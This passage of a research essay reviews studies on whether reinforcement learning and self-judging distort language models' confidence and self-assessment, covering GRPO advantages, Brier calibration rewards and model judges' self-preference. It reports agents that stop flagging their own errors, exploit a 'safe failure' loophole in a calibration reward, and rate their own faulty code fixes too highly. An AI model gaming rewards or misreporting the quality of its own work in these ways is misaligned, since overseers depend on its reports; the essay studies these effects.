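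To attribute overconfidence to a success filter, an experimenter would have to compare the filtered loop with an unfiltered one that has the same sampling settings, number of training steps and number of passes over each answer. Only the additional overconfidence in the filtered loop could be due to selecting successes.

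## Does reinforcement learning from checked outcomes distort self-assessment?

Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards trains agents on the failed attempts that a success filter would discard, as well as on the successes. But the reward depends only on whether the work passed, so the agent gets no reward for judging its own work correctly. Models often state higher confidence after this training, but their accuracy usually rises too, so it is hard to tell whether they have become more overconfident. The same method can teach an agent to estimate its chances of success well if developers also reward accurate estimates.

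### How GRPO assigns credit

Most of the studies in this area use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a check gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token the model wrote in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

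Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and four pass. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. A rare success therefore counts much more than any single failure. But the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the successes together get no more weight than the failures together. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

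This formula has no counterpart to the extra weight that Gervais and Odean's trader gives to his successes. If GRPO distorts an agent's view of itself, it must do so by applying a single advantage to everything the agent wrote, including what it wrote about its own work.

### When an agent admits that it failed

In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) trained agents to answer questions by writing SQL database queries. After each query, the agent saw the result or an error message, then flagged its answer as correct or wrong. The reward depended only on the answer.

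Suppose four of an agent's eight attempts fail, and the agent labels two of the failures as wrong and two as correct. All four failures have an advantage of −1, so training makes the two accurate labels less likely along with the faulty queries. If the agent labels one of its passing answers as wrong, that attempt has an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the mistaken label. Zhu concludes that outcome rewards teach agents to stop reporting real errors and to doubt their successes.

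The argument does not fully support that conclusion, because a failed attempt that claims success has the same advantage of −1. After a failure, the probabilities of the two flags must add up to one, so training cannot lower both. On average the two effects cancel, just as a model's average update is zero when it trains on its own unfiltered answers. The outcome reward is therefore closer to neutral toward honesty than to a penalty on it. The cancellation can fail if training updates the model several times on the same attempts. It also fails if the flag affects what happens next, as when an agent decides that its query is wrong and writes another.

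Zhu's results for a 7B agent that could make up to six queries are mixed. After training with a variant of GRPO, 22.8% of the answers it flagged as correct were wrong, down from 25.0%, so by this measure the agent became slightly less overconfident. But it remained underconfident, since 44.4% of the answers it flagged as wrong were right, down from 54.3%.

Much of the fall in overconfidence came from better queries. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 75.1%, so the error rate fell from 31.3% to 24.9%. A user who accepted only the answers flagged as correct would have cut the error rate by 6.3 percentage points before training, but by only 2.1 points afterwards. Zhu's averages imply that the agent correctly flagged about 27% of its wrong answers before training and about 16% afterwards.

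The agent may have learned not to report errors, as Zhu suggests. But training may instead have removed the errors that were easiest to notice, such as queries that returned an error message, and left those that produced a plausible but wrong table. The averages also fit this second explanation, since errors fell by 6.4 points overall and errors that the agent flagged account for about 4.5 of those points.

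A 3B agent became much more underconfident with the same training. The share of its "wrong" flags that were mistaken rose from 18.7% to 36.5%. When agents could make only one query and the flag came too late to affect the outcome, GRPO barely changed this share in either model tested.

### Confidence rises, but so does accuracy

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. The model's mean confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the average gap between the two did not widen. But the model was still wrong more than half the time, and because it was about 98% confident in nearly every answer, its confidence would give users little help in finding the mistakes.

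Ma and colleagues also report a positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. They measured confidence from the model's output probabilities and from the numerical confidence it stated. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks.

| | Output probabilities, before | Output probabilities, after GRPO | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after GRPO |
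|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that this training makes overconfidence worse, but of the four calibration comparisons in the table, only the PCE for output probabilities rose. PCE is hard to interpret here because, by the paper's formula, it can never exceed ECE, yet it does in several of the results. The researchers probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. AUROC fell more consistently, with the trained model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones by both measures of confidence.

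They also prove that a model would earn the highest reward by putting all its probability on a single response. They present this as proof that outcome rewards force a model to do so, but a model that divided its probability between two correct solutions would earn just as much. The reward alone therefore does not explain the concentration, which is common in practice. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO narrowed the range of first tokens a model was likely to write, in an experiment where another model supplied the rewards.

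A clearer case of overconfidence appears on questions the model did not train on. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training with outcome rewards raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

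A single change in confidence could explain both results. The reported figures imply that the model's average stated confidence rose from about 93% before training to close to 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on the other questions. Its accuracy on HotpotQA also rose greatly, by more than its confidence did, but its accuracy on the other questions did not improve. The researchers had not asked the model to state its confidence during this training, so the increase in confidence was a side effect.

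Other stages of training besides reinforcement learning also make models overconfident. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five models that had only learned to predict text, and to versions trained further to follow instructions. The original models each assigned a probability of at least 95% to between 38 and 104 wrong answers. The further-trained versions did so 10 to 35 times as often. The researchers also tested one family of models after each stage of training. Imitating example answers narrowed the model's choice of first token, and learning from people's preferences between answers then widened the gap between the chosen token and the alternatives. An experimenter who compares a finished model with the original and attributes the whole difference to reinforcement learning may therefore be blaming the wrong stage.

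### Guessing instead of abstaining

An ordinary outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so a model that maximises its reward should always guess. It can learn to do this without changing its estimate of its own ability, just as a student might answer every question on a test that has no penalty for mistakes.

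In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. They compared accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) only on questions that all the models in a family had attempted.

| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
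| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| After imitating written reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| After reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| After imitating written reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

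The trained models abstained much less, but in the Qwen models almost all of the drop came with training to imitate written reasoning. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the number of unanswered questions and slightly lowered the expected calibration error, which imitation had raised. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, attempted far more questions than DeepSeek-V3 and was better calibrated on those that both attempted. Tu and colleagues report that R1 had only modest accuracy on the questions V3 had left unanswered. Attempting more questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model overestimates its chances of answering correctly.

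### Reasoning and tools that reveal mistakes

In some comparisons, models trained to reason are better calibrated than models that are not. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with standard models built from the same base models. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration. On TriviaQA, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the standard version, although their accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 71.8%).

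That reasoning version was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so its advantage does not show that reinforcement learning itself improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits such as considering other answers and going back over earlier steps. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models wrote more, and got worse when the researchers removed these habits from the text. Standard models also became better calibrated when given a few examples of such reasoning.

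The model that Damani and colleagues trained with outcome rewards may have been poorly calibrated partly because its responses to HotpotQA questions averaged only 92 tokens, which leaves little room to consider a second answer. Reinforcement learning may improve calibration when it teaches a model to check its work at length, but harm calibration when the model learns to answer quickly.

The effect on self-assessment also depends on what the agent can check. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave a 3B model either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for maths. They tested it without a tool, with a tool but no further training, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three conditions. The table gives its mean confidence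 in those wrong answers.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Reinforcement learning made the search agent more confident in its mistakes and the code agent less confident in its own. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a search almost always returns something that looks relevant, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. In the finance model, too, the trader's bias lasts longer when his results are less informative about his ability. However, the search and code agents differed in both their tools and their questions, so the difference in confidence might come partly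 from the subject matter. The code agent was also still at least 86% confident in its wrong answers.

### Why a Brier reward favours the true probability

Developers can give the agent a reason to state its chances accurately by adding the Brier score to its reward. Suppose an agent's answer has a probability p of being right and the agent states a confidence q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

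p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated probability does not affect the last term. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the agent minimizes its average penalty by stating the true probability. If it has a 70% chance of success and claims 90%, its average penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

Damani and colleagues subtract this penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. The average reward is then

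p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the agent gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. Some scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual result, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated as 50%, would earn −0.19 on average. The agent could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

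The HotpotQA model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for the model trained with outcome rewards alone. The Brier reward also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model's confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On the six other question sets, this model was much better calibrated than the original model, with an ECE of 0.21 rather than 0.40, but still far from well calibrated. Asking the model trained on outcomes alone to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

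### When a calibration reward goes wrong

The combined reward gives an agent little reason to try hard questions. If an agent raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%, its average outcome reward rises by 0.10, but its average combined reward rises only from 0.01 to 0.04. An agent that gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is barely less. Xuan and colleagues call this loophole "safe failure". When they trained the 3B search agent with the combined reward, ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

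They closed the loophole with a reward of at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose to 45.5%, but ECE was 0.303, so the agent lost much of its gain in calibration. The loss of accuracy was not universal. A 7B agent trained with the combined reward became more accurate on Natural Questions, though less so on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues' model lost less than one point.

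Ma and colleagues avoided the conflict by rewarding the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for calibration. Across the five maths benchmarks, their model averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the model trained with the combined reward.

GRPO can also distort a sound calibration reward when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts score slightly higher. If it doesn't, they score lower by four times that margin, so the 70% forecasts do better on average. But after the division, the 90% forecasts have an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Their average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so GRPO reinforces the overconfident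 forecast.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect when they trained a 4B model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. They used a logarithmic reward, but the example works for either rule. GRPO produced an ECE of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which do not divide, produced 0.038 and 0.040. The yes-or-no predictions were almost equally accurate in every case.

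Of the mechanisms in these experiments, this one is closest to the trader's bias, because it penalizes confident forecasts too little when they are wrong. But it also pushes forecasts below 50% towards zero, so the model becomes too certain in both directions. This is overprecision, not an inflated view of its ability. The example also depends on all the forecasts in a group having the same result, whereas several attempts at one coding task can have different results.

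### What agents learn when training scores their forecasts

Zhu added a simpler bonus of 0.1 to the SQL agents' reward whenever an agent's flag matched the outcome. In a group with both passes and failures, this changes little because the reward for the outcome is ten times as large. When every attempt fails, however, the rewards differ only by the bonus. If the agent correctly flags half of those attempts as failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the 0.1 difference into advantages of +1 for those attempts and −1 for the others. The agent therefore learns most about honesty from tasks on which ordinary GRPO would teach it nothing. Zhu removed the bonus for the last third of training to focus on accuracy.

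The 7B agent's "wrong" flags were mistaken 7.7% of the time, down from 44.4% with ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.5%. But judging from the reported averages, it now flagged only about 2% of its answers as wrong and caught about 6% of its errors, down from 16% with ordinary GRPO. Of the answers it flagged as correct, 22.4% were still wrong. But a 3B agent limited to one query caught about as many of its errors as it did with ordinary GRPO, and almost all its "wrong" flags were justified.

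A related problem is that agents that state their confidence as a percentage tend to use only a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this tendency persisted throughout training with calibration rewards and limited the range of values that models tried. If a model never states 40%, training can't show whether 40% would have earned a higher reward. Training the model first on examples with a wide range of confidence levels improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes a different remedy, in which the model produces its confidence as a continuous quantity that training adjusts directly, so improvement doesn't depend on the model sampling a better number.

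These methods mostly score confidence in a finished answer, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the idea to an agent in the middle of a task. At every step in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a 7B agent stated its chance of success. The agent attempted each task six times, and training scored each estimate against the result of the attempt in which it was made. With four versions of the reward, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. A comparison agent, which received the outcome reward and a bonus for stating its confidence in the right format, ended with an ECE of 0.43, so ordinary outcome training left the agent's existing overconfidence almost unchanged.

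Much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores over all steps were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than this constant estimate.

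The agent also got better at predicting early in a task whether it would succeed. On the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A supervisor could use such estimates to decide which tasks to hand to a person before the agent has spent much time on them.

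Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but did not detectably improve its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. The training method may be partly responsible. If all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers every estimate for that task, which teaches the agent about the task but not about what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

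In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training improved the agent's ability to tell attempts at the same task apart, but only in the first few steps. A single run also raised the success rate from 14.6% to 26.2%.

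## Do model judges favour their own work?

Developers can check code with unit tests and maths answers against a known solution, but they have no such test for a summary or a research plan. They often ask a language model to grade this kind of work, sometimes the same model that produced it. If model judges favour their own work, an agent that reviews itself will approve too much of it.

Four things can make a judge appear to favour itself. Self-recognition is a judge's ability to tell its own text from other text. Self-preference is its tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. The ownership effect is a change in a model's rating of the same text when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A judge may also rank its own work first because the work is better, which is not a bias.

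A model might recognise its own essay and still mark it fairly, or it might prefer its essay without recognising it, because it likes short paragraphs and writes them. The ownership effect can occur even when the model did not write the text.

### Subtracting the quality of the work

The simplest test counts how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's and treats anything above half as bias. A good model would fail this test just for being good. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract an independent measure of quality:

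self-preference = share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which its answer is better

Suppose a model and a rival answer 100 questions, and on each question exactly one of them is right. If the model's answer is right 70 times and, as the judge, it picks its own answer 70 times, its self-preference is zero. Compared with an even split, the same 70 picks would look like a bias of 20 points.

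A score of zero can still hide mistakes. The judge might have picked its own answer on 61 of the 70 questions it got right and on 9 of the 30 it got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the measure into unearned credit and unrecognised merit:

self-preference = (0.30 × 9/30) − (0.70 × 9/70) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

An agent that reviewed its own work this way would still approve nine wrong answers, so several studies examine unearned credit separately.

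Chen, Wang and colleagues found a case in which a model's apparent bias towards its own answers disappears. They compared how Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered 500 general requests. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%, so Qwen seemed to favour itself. But the combined verdict of three outside models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen rated them 2.2 points too low.

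The outside standard is too imprecise to measure differences this small. On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, it matched human annotators' judgments 74% of the time and gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from the annotators.

### Recognition or familiarity

Early work attributed models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. They fine-tuned models until self-recognition was nearly perfect. To test whether recognition caused the preference, they also fine-tuned models on other properties of text that might explain the link.

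The same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different explanation, that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns a high probability (summarised in Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*). A model's own output usually has low perplexity, so a judge could favour it without recognising it. If this is right, the judge should be just as generous to a person's writing when its perplexity is equally low.

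Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same lively style. This cut the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. The result fits both explanations, because rewriting makes a text harder to recognise and less familiar.

These two Llama models had learned only to predict text, so their self-preference did not come from later training. In another comparison, self-preference was 25.6 points for the 8B model and 0.2 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

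### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers don't need outside judges. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and coding questions. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, because the order can sway a judge.

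Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answer to a maths question with another model's, and only one was correct, it was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73% of the time.

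Both maths figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one on 95 of 100 questions, and it picks its own answer on 93 of them. If it also picks four of its five wrong answers, 93 of the 97 times it chooses its own answer are still correct.

Chen, Wei and colleagues describe this as overconfidence and contrast the 86% with the model's rate of choosing itself across all maths comparisons, which was 55%. This makes the difference look too large, because the 55% includes questions that both models got right, where the judge could declare a tie.

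A judge can also defend its own wrong answer without preferring its own work. A model that misunderstood a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and would then favour any answer with the same mistake, whoever wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges defended their errors less often when they wrote out long reasoning before giving a verdict, perhaps because this gave them a second chance to solve the problem.

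### Testing judges on other models' mistakes

To separate self-preference from poor judgement, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and kept the rival answer the same. If the judge votes for its own inferior answers more often than for other models', the excess is self-preference.

They applied this test to experiments from four earlier studies. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. In the paper's introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but in the abstract they use the same figure for a different quantity, so the individual results are a better guide. The table shows the results for six Qwen2.5 models, based on the requests and answers that Chen, Wang and colleagues released.

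| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was in effect picking winners at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues had reported a self-preference of 41.7 points for it, but random picks could also produce that score. If a weak model's answers should win 8% of the time and it judges at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time. The 42-point difference would be measured as bias even though the judge has no preference.

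The correction also reverses Chen, Wang and colleagues' finding that larger models show less self-preference. In the table, larger models vote for their own inferior answers less often, but they favour them more strongly over other models' inferior answers. The 32B model gave its own inferior answers a 22.3% chance on average, compared with about 10% for other models' inferior answers.

Some of that excess may be deserved, however, because the test matches answers by whether they lost, not by how badly. A large model's losing answers may be nearly as good as the winning ones, while the answers that replace them may come from weaker models and be much worse.

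### Judges that underrate themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own answers over others of nearly equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 requests on a ten-point scale, and the researchers matched answers whose average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against the matched answers from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times.

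As a baseline, the researchers showed the judge pairs of equally good answers by other models, named one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it both times. The table shows five of the 20 models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
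| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the other answer equally rarely. Its score is near zero because it usually changed its choice when the order changed, so the score is not evidence of fairness.

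The baseline used by Yang, Hu and colleagues does not remove the effect of a judge's style preferences, although they argue that it does. Their formula counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently, whatever its preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have marked down its own answers for a feature that it would mark down in anyone's writing. GPT-5 and Gemini may also have misjudged which answers were equal, since the correlation between their scores was only 0.66.

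*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's rating of itself with the average rating from other judges and also found biases in both directions. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-flash rated itself 90% higher. The other judges may share a taste that GPT-4o or GLM-4-flash lacks, so these gaps may reflect differences in taste as well as bias.

Newer models showed little self-preference on average in a test that gave them no writing style to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 of 200 prewritten story elements. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

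Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that had given almost everything the same scores.

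The selections contained clues to which model had made them. A simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges may not have detected these clues, or they may have detected them and still judged fairly. Individual judges still differed widely after the controls, so an average near zero may combine judges that favour their own work with judges that mark it down.

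### The same answer under a different owner

Studies of the ownership effect compare ratings of the same text, so they do not need to measure its quality. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the user's turn or the model's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options, so the model had not chosen most of the answers that appeared as its own.

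The six open models tested and GPT-5.2 were all more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn. The table gives the increase in confidence, in percentage points, for three ways of measuring it.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice of words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

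The abstract's figure of up to 26% is close to the open models' average on the last measure, though their individual results ranged from 1.5 to 46.1 points. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model takes having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. That inference would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer itself. A model that gets 70% of such questions right should trust its own choice more than an option picked at random, which is right 25% of the time. But here the researchers chose the answer. The model treats what appears to be its own action as evidence, like the model in Ortega and colleagues' example that picks a box at random and becomes certain that the box holds the prize.

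The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. In the multiple-choice test, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. But three of the four options are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration in this test. Even with the answers in the user's turn, average confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243%, instead of 100%.

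Better evidence for the remedy comes from GSM8K, the set of easier maths questions, where the models judged answers they had generated themselves. Attributing these answers to the user lowered average confidence by 10 to 20 points and ECE by 0.08 to 0.14. The improvement varied widely and was close to zero for the two largest Qwen and Gemma models.

Khullar and colleagues found a similar effect when coding models reviewed their own work. The models wrote fixes for real software bugs from SWE-bench and rated how likely each fix was to be correct on a ten-point scale. The project's tests showed which fixes worked. When the fix appeared in a user message in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did both in the same response.

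When models rated a fix in the same response in which they wrote it, a random faulty fix got a higher rating than a random working one about 11 times in 100, compared with about once in 100 when they rated it in a fresh conversation. Models mainly gave higher ratings to faulty fixes in the same response, while their ratings of working fixes changed less.

The drop in AUROC seems to require both that the model wrote the fix and that the conversation shows it doing so. The same models could spot the faulty fixes in a fresh conversation, so a misunderstanding of the bug can't explain the drop. The layout of the conversation doesn't fully explain it either, because AUROC remained at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as though it had written them.

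### What a label does

Chae and colleagues tested whether telling a judge who had made something would change its score. They paired one of the judge's own selections of story elements with one of another model's that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection three times labelled "your own selection" and three times labelled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

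Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when the selections were labelled as their own, while the true source had no significant effect. All ten judges showed this preference, though the gap is small enough that it would mostly matter in close comparisons.

Much of the gap came from lower scores for work labelled as another model's. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with no label, while the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28. The judges differed. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 for the "own" label and barely changed them for the other label, while GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores for the "own" label and lowered them by 0.34 for the other.

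In this test, GPT-5.5 marked down the work of others, which is closer to what Moore and Healy call overplacement (ranking oneself too high against others) than to overestimation. A developer who measured only the gap between the two labels would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 inflated the scores of its own work.

The effect also appeared when the judges reviewed 90 research proposals written by the models, but it was smaller and less uniform. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and made proposals seem more novel, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

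### Preferring one's own output to better human work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It holds the models to the standards it expects of human work, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the November 2026 round met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

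The human work was better, so quality cannot justify that preference. But the models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, so they may have missed what made the human work better and might have preferred any model's output to it. Roytburg and colleagues' method could test this by replacing the judge's own output with one of similar quality from a different model. If the judge still preferred the replacement to the human work, self-preference would not be the explanation.

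### A biased verdict is not yet a biased belief about ability

The results on faulty code come closest to biased self-attribution, which includes taking too little blame for failures. A coding model that judges its own faulty fixes too leniently does something similar. But the trader in Gervais and Odean's model sees the dividend and knows that his signal was wrong, then misjudges what his results imply about his ability. The coding model misjudges whether the fix works, without having seen the test results.

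The trader also needs a history of successes, whereas the ownership effect can appear on the first answer in a conversation. Moving that answer to the user's turn can remove much of the effect at once. Over-crediting successes can only raise the trader's opinion of himself, but some model judges appear to underrate their own work.

A model can overrate the fix it has just written and still correctly estimate that only one in five of its fixes works. The experiments on model judges tested how they rate particular pieces of work, so they do not show whether a model also overrates its general ability.

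The first error could lead to the second if an agent kept a record of its own verdicts. Suppose it completes 50 of 100 tasks, correctly approves all 50, and also approves 20 of its 50 failures. Its recorded success rate is then 70%. An agent that trusted this record would overestimate its true success rate by 20 percentage points, even if it weighed every recorded success and failure correctly.

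## What happens when the model's own verdict is the reward?

When a developer has no unit tests or answer key, the model can supply its own reward, and any error in its judgement shapes what it learns. Early in training, this often works about as well as using correct answers. But the reward can keep rising after the model's accuracy starts to fall.

### Three rewards a model can give itself

The simplest self-given reward is agreement with the majority. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a maths model this way:

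1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
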